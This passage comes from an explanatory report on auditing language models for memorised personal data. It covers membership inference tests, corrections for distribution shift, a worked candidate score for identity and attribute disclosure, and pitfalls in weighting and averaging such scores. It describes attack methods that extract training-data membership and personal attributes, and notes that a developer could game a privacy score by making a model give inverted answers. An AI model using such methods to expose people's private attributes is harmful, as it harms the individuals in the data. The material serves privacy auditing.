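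To make the list, the auditor chooses the largest acceptable share of false accusations, q, and sorts the m documents by p-value, smallest first. The list includes the first r documents, where r is the largest number for which the r-th p-value is at most r × q / m. With 100 documents and a q of 10%, a list of five requires the fifth p-value to be at most 0.005. An auditor would need at least 199 outside documents to get a p-value that small.

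Niu and colleagues tried this on research papers from the training data of a Pythia model. For single papers, the audit detected 15.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, much better than chance. When half of the papers in a collection were members, it detected a difference in the collection around 75% of the time with 30 papers and every time with 100. Yet the lists identified fewer than 10% of the members. An auditor might therefore be able to tell that a developer had used documents about Ruth, but not which ones. However, forty short mentions of her would give much less evidence than forty research papers, and Niu and colleagues didn't group documents by person.

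### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning usually means several passes through a much smaller dataset, so membership is easier to detect. The original model also makes a convenient reference.

A membership test can measure how much fine-tuning lowered the loss on a text. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) found that the largest drops are poor evidence, because they come from words typical of the subject, which also become more probable in texts the model didn't train on. The best evidence came from tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts worse than the original did, because the deterioration is slightly smaller in texts it trained on. Their test compares the two models over many short runs of tokens and counts the runs that favour membership, so a few extreme tokens can't decide the result. Its average AUC over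 eleven datasets was 0.839, against 0.754 for the best earlier test.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) introduces another test, EZ-MIA, which relies on the tokens the model gets wrong. On a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the test detected 66.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 17.5% for an earlier method. An audit using the earlier method would have seriously understated how much the model revealed about its training set.

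The table applies the precision formula to these results and to two others from Niu and colleagues, all at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Test and fine-tuning data | Members detected | Positives correct if 1% are members | If 10% are | If 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, eleven datasets | 14.6% | 13% | 62% | 94% |
| Niu and colleagues, synthetic web text | 15.2% | 13% | 63% | 94% |
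| Niu and colleagues, medical questions and answers | 53.5% | 35% | 86% | 98% |
| EZ-MIA, Wikipedia text | 66.3% | 40% | 88% | 99% |

The medical result deserves the most attention because the model had seen each record only twice. But the gain from the test is smaller than its high precision suggests. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 89,732 of the collection's 112,165 records, so someone who knew this and picked a record at random would already have an 80% chance of picking a member. A positive result raises that chance to 99.5%, a gain of about 20 percentage points. The person would also have read the patient's question and the answer before running the test.

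The audit requires token probabilities and some records whose membership the auditor already knows. A developer can supply these more easily than an outsider can obtain them. The results also depend on the choice of outside records. When these contained too many long answers, the share of false accusations exceeded the 10% limit in collections with few members.

### Correcting for texts that differ anyway

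Outside auditors rarely have a set of texts that they know the developer left out of training and that resembles the training data. Cebere, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, correct for the differences between the two sets. They first train a separate classifier to estimate, from the text alone, the probability π that a text was in the training data. They then randomly discard some of the guesses that are easy to make from the text alone. In one version, if π is above a half, they keep a guess with probability (1 − π)/π. If π is 0.8, they keep one guess in four.

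They tested this on GPT-2 after 150 passes through a set of Wikipedia articles, using machine-written text as the outside examples. The audit gives a lower limit on the privacy loss, expressed as the distance μ between two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The correction lowered μ from 1.856 to between 0.670 and 0.758, depending on the classifier. If the trade-off curve has the Gaussian shape that the audit assumes, the largest possible gain falls from about 65 percentage points to between 26 and 30. The drop shows that an uncorrected audit can be badly misleading, but it doesn't measure how much of the apparent leakage came from differences between the two sets of text, because the corrected figures are deliberately cautious.

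Some comparisons remain uninformative even after the correction. Cebere and colleagues considered an audit that treats company e-mails from Enron as members and messages from a spam collection as non-members. A classifier can separate the two sets almost perfectly without the audited model, with an AUC of about 0.98, so the corrected limit falls to zero. The model may still leak information about the Enron e-mails, but this comparison can't detect it.

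### Where membership belongs in a score

Membership should count towards a combined score when being in the training set reveals something sensitive, as the presence of Ruth's post about tomatoes reveals her diagnosis. This harm is an attribute disclosure, so the score can measure it using the test's gain over the attacker's prior knowledge and the sensitivity of the diagnosis. A series of tests over candidate diagnoses belongs under attribute disclosure for the same reason. Adding a separate term for membership in either case would count the same harm twice.

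The theorem by Kulynych and colleagues instead uses the success of the strongest possible membership test as an upper limit on how well an attacker can single someone out or infer an attribute. The best test researchers have tried may be much weaker, so a low AUC on that test does not establish a limit on other attacks.

For most models, a membership test is more useful as a diagnostic than as a measure of disclosure. A developer can run the same test after two passes through the data and after ten, or before and after removing duplicate documents, to see whether the change made individual texts easier to detect. If the test gives strong results on a model fine-tuned on medical records, the developer should check whether the model also reveals diagnoses. The developer should do this even if the results are weak, because the model may have learned a patient's diagnosis from a sentence that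 the developer did not test.

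## What is lost when the parts become one number

A developer who has measured how often a model names people and how often it reveals their diagnoses could weight each rate by the harm from that kind of disclosure and add them up. The National Academies include both outcomes in their definition of disclosure risk, which is the probability that someone learns or infers a person's sensitive information, or re-identifies them. But the two outcomes aren't necessarily equally harmful. To set the weights, the developer has to compare the harm from different facts and the harm to different people, and harm is hard to measure even for one fact about one person.

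### Risk, harm and false disclosures

In 1993 the statistician Diane Lambert separated the risk of disclosure from the harm. According to *Appendix to Disclosure Limitation in Longitudinal Linked Data* (Abowd and Woodcock, 2001), the risk was that an intruder would identify a released record, and the harm depended on what the intruder learned from it. She also stressed that the intruder's beliefs matter even when they are false. A false disclosure can do as much harm as a true one, or more. If a neighbour wrongly decides that a record is Ruth's and reads in it that she has HIV, Ruth may lose friends or work over an illness she never had.

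An intruder can also decide not to match anyone. Duncan and Lambert, in *The Risk of Disclosure for Microdata*, describe this choice as a comparison of two losses, one from naming the wrong record and one from missing a target who was in the file. Suppose the target is certainly in the file, the best candidate has a 40% chance of being right, and missing the target is a loss of 1. If a wrong match is also a loss of 1, the expected loss from matching is 0.6, so the intruder goes ahead. If a wrong match is a loss of 3, the expected loss is 1.8 and the intruder gives up. Someone who only wants to embarrass the statistical office has little to lose by being wrong, and will announce a match however unlikely it is. When wrong matches are hard to deny and as damaging as right ones, Duncan and Lambert want the office to convince intruders that matching is unwise.

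This kind of deterrence works badly for a language model. Someone who asks a chatbot about Ruth's health faces no penalty for a wrong answer and may be unable to check it. The model may produce "lupus" as fluently as "diabetes".

False statements like this do not belong in a combined score, because most of them have nothing to do with memorisation. If the model invented the lupus, removing Ruth's data from the training set would not prevent the false claim. A few false statements are memorised, as when a model repeats a newspaper's mistaken report that Ruth was convicted of theft. A developer could count false statements about real people separately and search the training data to find which ones came from it. d'Entremont and colleagues make a similar separation when they acknowledge that incorrect claims can cause harm but assess only successful disclosures.

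*Statistical disclosure risk* (Skinner, 2012) also divides disclosure risk into harm and potential, which is the ability to achieve a true disclosure. A combined score needs both, but Skinner argues that statistical science is better suited to assessing potential.

### A candidate score for a language model

As of December 2026, no published score appears to combine identity and attribute disclosure for the personal data a language model has memorised. The score below is a new, untested example, made for this report to show what such a score would involve.

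For each person, the tester lists some facts, including the person's name. K is the set of facts an attacker knows, and q(K) is the probability that an attacker knows exactly those facts and no others, so the values of q(K) add up to 1. For each fact u that the attacker doesn't know, g(u, K) is the gain: how often the model gives u correctly when prompted with K, minus how often it would do so if it had never trained on this person's data. The weight w(u) reflects how harmful it is to disclose u. Then

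score = sum over K of q(K) × (sum over u not in K of w(u) × g(u, K))

If u is the name, the term measures identity disclosure. For any other fact, it measures attribute disclosure.

Suppose that, of the people who might ask about Ruth, half know only her name, 30% are colleagues who know her name and job, and 20% have read an anonymous account of a nurse with diabetes and want to know who she is. The weights are 1 for her diagnosis, 0.5 for her name and 0.1 for her job.

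| Attacker knows | q(K) | Unknown fact | Model correct | Baseline | Gain | Weight | Added to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.5 | Diagnosis | 30% | 10% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Name | 0.5 | Job | 45% | 5% | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Name, job | 0.3 | Diagnosis | 50% | 10% | 0.40 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Job, diagnosis | 0.2 | Name | 25% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Total | | | | | | | 0.26 |

Ruth's score of 0.26 is the average weighted gain for an attacker drawn at random from this mix, given that an attack happens. To get an overall risk, the developer would also have to multiply this score by the probability of an attack, as d'Entremont and colleagues do for search data.

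Orooji and Knapp's formula would count the colleague four times, but here the colleague counts once.

The candidate score also gives the diagnosis its own term, which isn't reduced because Ruth is hard to pick out. In the clinic's table, the tabular formula would divide the harm by three, although her neighbour is certain to learn that she has diabetes. Two of the other six patients have diabetes, so a guess based on that rate would be right a third of the time, and the neighbour gains about 0.67 over that guess. Duncan and Lambert likewise warn that a low risk of identity disclosure doesn't imply a low risk of attribute disclosure. In their example, an outsider can't tell the respondents apart, so every record is equally likely to be the target's, but the outsider can still estimate the target's income with a small likely error by choosing a record near the middle of the range.

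This repair depends on the choice of baseline. Francis and Wagner would let the guesser use every record except Ruth's. The other two women in her group both have diabetes, so that guesser would also get her diagnosis right, and the neighbour's gain would fall to zero. The simpler baseline makes more sense here because two patients are too few to represent a population, but Francis and Wagner's would make more sense if the group had 2,000 women who all had diabetes.

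### When the gain is negative

If Ruth does not have lupus but the model always answers "lupus" when asked about her health, its accuracy is 0% against a baseline of 10%, so its gain is −0.10. If the score includes negative gains, this false diagnosis cancels out part of what the model reveals about her elsewhere. If the score counts negative gains as zero, the model looks as safe as one that guesses at the baseline rate.

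Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, show how misleading a single score can be. To compare ways of removing clues about people from text, they had a language model guess each person's attributes from the edited version. They scored each method by how much the model's confidence in the true value rose, counting any fall as zero. One editing program swapped clues about sex instead of deleting them, writing "he" for "she" and "wife" for "husband". On descriptions of clinical cases, it misled the model about sex 74% of the time and got the best privacy score of all the programs tested on those cases. But when Duong and colleagues told the model about the swap, its average confidence in the true sex rose from 25% to 77%, because the edited text still contained the information.

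A developer could cheat in the same way by training a chatbot to give the wrong answer to every yes-or-no question about a person. Anyone who discovered the rule could reverse the answers. To catch this, Duong and colleagues also count cases where the guesser's confidence in the truth moves more than five percentage points in either direction. A developer using the candidate score could likewise report the facts on which the model does much worse than its baseline.

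### Existing scores for language models

Several published scores reduce the privacy of a language model to one number, but they combine measures other than identity and attribute disclosure risk. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) concerns methods that try to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain texts. Its privacy score is the harmonic mean of four results, all from membership tests. Each result is 1 minus the difference in AUC between the altered model and a model trained without the texts. Suppose the AUCs match on three tests, but on the fourth the AUC is 0.9 for the altered model and 0.5 for the other. The score is still 0.86, so a reader could easily miss the failure on the fourth test.

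The Privacy Risk Score in *aiXamine* (2025) combines benchmarks that test for leaks of training data with benchmarks that test how well a model recognises personal information and handles sensitive prompts. A model could therefore score better by responding more cautiously, even if it had memorised just as much.

The measure most like the candidate score comes from genetics. In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models that learn from DNA sequences much as other language models learn from text. They planted 100 random sequences in the training data, each between one and 20 times. They then measured how much better each model predicted the planted sequences than unseen DNA, what share of the planted sequences it could complete, and how well a membership test worked on its training data. They put the three results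 on a common scale, with 1 as the worst, and used the highest as the model's score, reasoning that a model is as exposed as its weakest point.

The largest model, Evo, scored 1.00, and the other three scored 0.48, 0.49 and 0.55. Despite their similar scores, two of these three completed very different shares of the planted sequences. SimpleDNALM, at 0.55, completed between 45% and 51%, depending on the dataset, while DNABERT-2, at 0.48, completed between 9% and 17%. Removing repeated sequences from the training data would probably help SimpleDNALM a great deal, since it completed far more of the sequences that appeared 20 times than of those that appeared once. It might do little for DNABERT-2, whose rate hardly changed with repetition. These differences are visible only because Nemecek and colleagues publish the three parts as well as the maximum. They leave attribute inference for later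 work.

### Adding up facts

Adding up harms assumes that each fact does the same damage whatever else the attacker learns. Suppose one model reveals both the home address and the working hours of 500 people out of 1,000. Another reveals the addresses of 500 people and the working hours of the other 500. The two models get the same average score however the facts are weighted. But a burglar needs to know both where someone lives and when they are out, so only the first model is much use to a burglar. A tester could add a weight for each dangerous pair of facts, but 20 facts make 190 pairs to consider.

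The total also depends on how the tester divides up the facts. If the list includes both "has diabetes" and "takes insulin", a model that reveals Ruth's illness may score almost double for it.

Even when every fact has the same weight, a single score hides which facts were disclosed. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) scores conversations, not memorised training data, by the share of 21 personal attributes that someone could correctly infer from them. The average was 0.405, or about eight and a half attributes, when any of three guesses could count, and 0.33 when only the first counted. How often a person feels depressed counts as much as any other attribute, so two people with the same score may have given away very different things.

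### Who chooses the weights

Suppose model P has an identity gain of 0.20 and an attribute gain of 0.10, while model Q has 0.10 and 0.25.

| Weights (identity, attribute) | Model P | Model Q | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Q |
| 1.5, 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Neither |
| 2, 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | P |

A developer who wants to release P can weight the two risks equally, and one who wants to release Q can double the weight for identity disclosure, both without falsifying any measurement.

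The best reply is to publish the break-even point. Readers then only need to agree on whether identifying someone is more than one and a half times as bad as revealing the attribute, not on exact weights. Some comparisons don't require this judgement. For example, a model with gains of 0.05 on both measures is better than both P and Q under any positive weights.

The people in the data might be better judges of harm than developers or statisticians. In an online experiment reported in *Experimental studies of disclosure risk, disclosure harm, topic sensitivity and survey participation*, Couper and colleagues asked people whether they would take part in a survey described to them. Under realistic conditions, information about the objective risk of disclosure made no difference to their answers, but the sensitivity of the topic and their own perceptions of risk and harm did. This suggests that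 people have opinions about harm that a developer could collect, although refusing a survey is only a rough guide to how much someone would mind a chatbot revealing the same facts.

An average of those opinions would still be wrong for many people. Ruth may tell everyone about her diabetes, while a pilot with the same diagnosis may fear for his job. The weights also set the scale, since doubling all of them doubles every score. A developer therefore can't use a safety limit from elsewhere, such as the re-identification threshold of 0.09 that Huang and colleagues cite from the privacy commissioner of Ontario.

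### Adding up people

An average over people can hide the ones who most need protection. The average gain is 0.001 if 1,000 people each have a gain of 0.001, and also if one person has a gain of 1 and the other 999 have none. Abowd and Woodcock list several ways that Lambert proposed to summarise the risk of identification over a whole file: the highest individual risk, the average, the total, and the number of people above a threshold. The table applies these summaries to gains, with a threshold of 0.5.

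| Summary | 1,000 people at 0.001 | 1 person at 1, 999 at 0 | 500 people at 1, 500 at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 500 |
| Maximum | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| People above 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 500 |

The maximum can be the same whether one person is badly affected or 500 are. The count shows that difference, but it would be zero if all 1,000 people scored 0.49. A developer can avoid most of these problems by publishing the whole distribution of individual scores, without names.

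Real data shows the same pattern. Francis and Wagner cite a reanalysis of the 2010 US census in which attackers could predict race or ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population, or roughly 900,000 people. In d'Entremont and colleagues' test of search data, the overall re-identification rate was below the limit they had set, but the rate in one region was above it.

The highest individual scores also need checking, because some of them will be due to luck. Suppose a model has memorised nothing and guesses each person's diagnosis correctly 10% of the time. If a tester asks it 100 times about each of 1,000 people, and every answer is an independent guess, the highest score will probably be about 20 correct answers, an apparent gain of ten percentage points. A tester should question the model again about the people with the highest scores and use only the new answers to estimate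 their gains.

### What the tester has to know and try

To calculate Ruth's score, the tester needs to know that she has diabetes. An audit of a million people would require a file of a million names with their diagnoses, addresses and jobs, which would be a serious privacy risk. Staufer avoided this by using facts from Wikidata, but most people have no entry there. A hospital can check a model against its own records, but the developer of a model trained on most of the public web has no such file. People who have kept their details private are the hardest to include in an audit.

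The score also depends on the wording of the prompts. When the attacker knew only Ruth's name, the model was right about her diagnosis 30% of the time. That 30% could be an average over ten wordings, nine with a success rate of 25% and one with 75%. If the baseline is 10% for every wording, an attacker who finds the best wording has a gain over the baseline of 0.65 instead of 0.20, and Ruth's score rises from 0.26 to about 0.49. The tester should report figures for both the average and the best wording, and give the baseline model the same choice of wordings.

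The tester can also report a separate result for each level of attacker knowledge, as Huang and colleagues do, instead of only an average over attackers. Ruth's weighted gain would be 0.24 for someone who knows only her name, 0.40 for a colleague and 0.10 for a reader of the anonymous account. These numbers don't depend on an estimate of how common each kind of attacker is.

The choice of attacking model also affects the results, though it rarely reverses a ranking. When Duong and colleagues changed the language model that did the guessing, the result changed in 124 of 504 comparisons between edited texts. Five of these changes were reversals, and in the other 119 a difference became statistically clear or stopped being so.

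A low score from weak tests is therefore poor evidence that a model has memorised little. In the translation experiment by Nazare and colleagues, a tester who used only the French prompts would have missed nearly all the telephone numbers that the English ones recovered. A developer can check whether tests are too weak by planting invented people in the training data, some in one document and some in twenty, and running the same tests on them. Nemecek and colleagues' planted DNA provided this kind of check. SimpleDNALM completed about a tenth of the sequences that appeared once and at least 88% of those that appeared 20 times, so their extraction test could detect heavy memorisation in that model. If a tester can't recover the diagnosis of an invented patient who appears in twenty documents, a score near zero for Ruth, who appears in forty, is very weak evidence that the model has memorised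 little about her.
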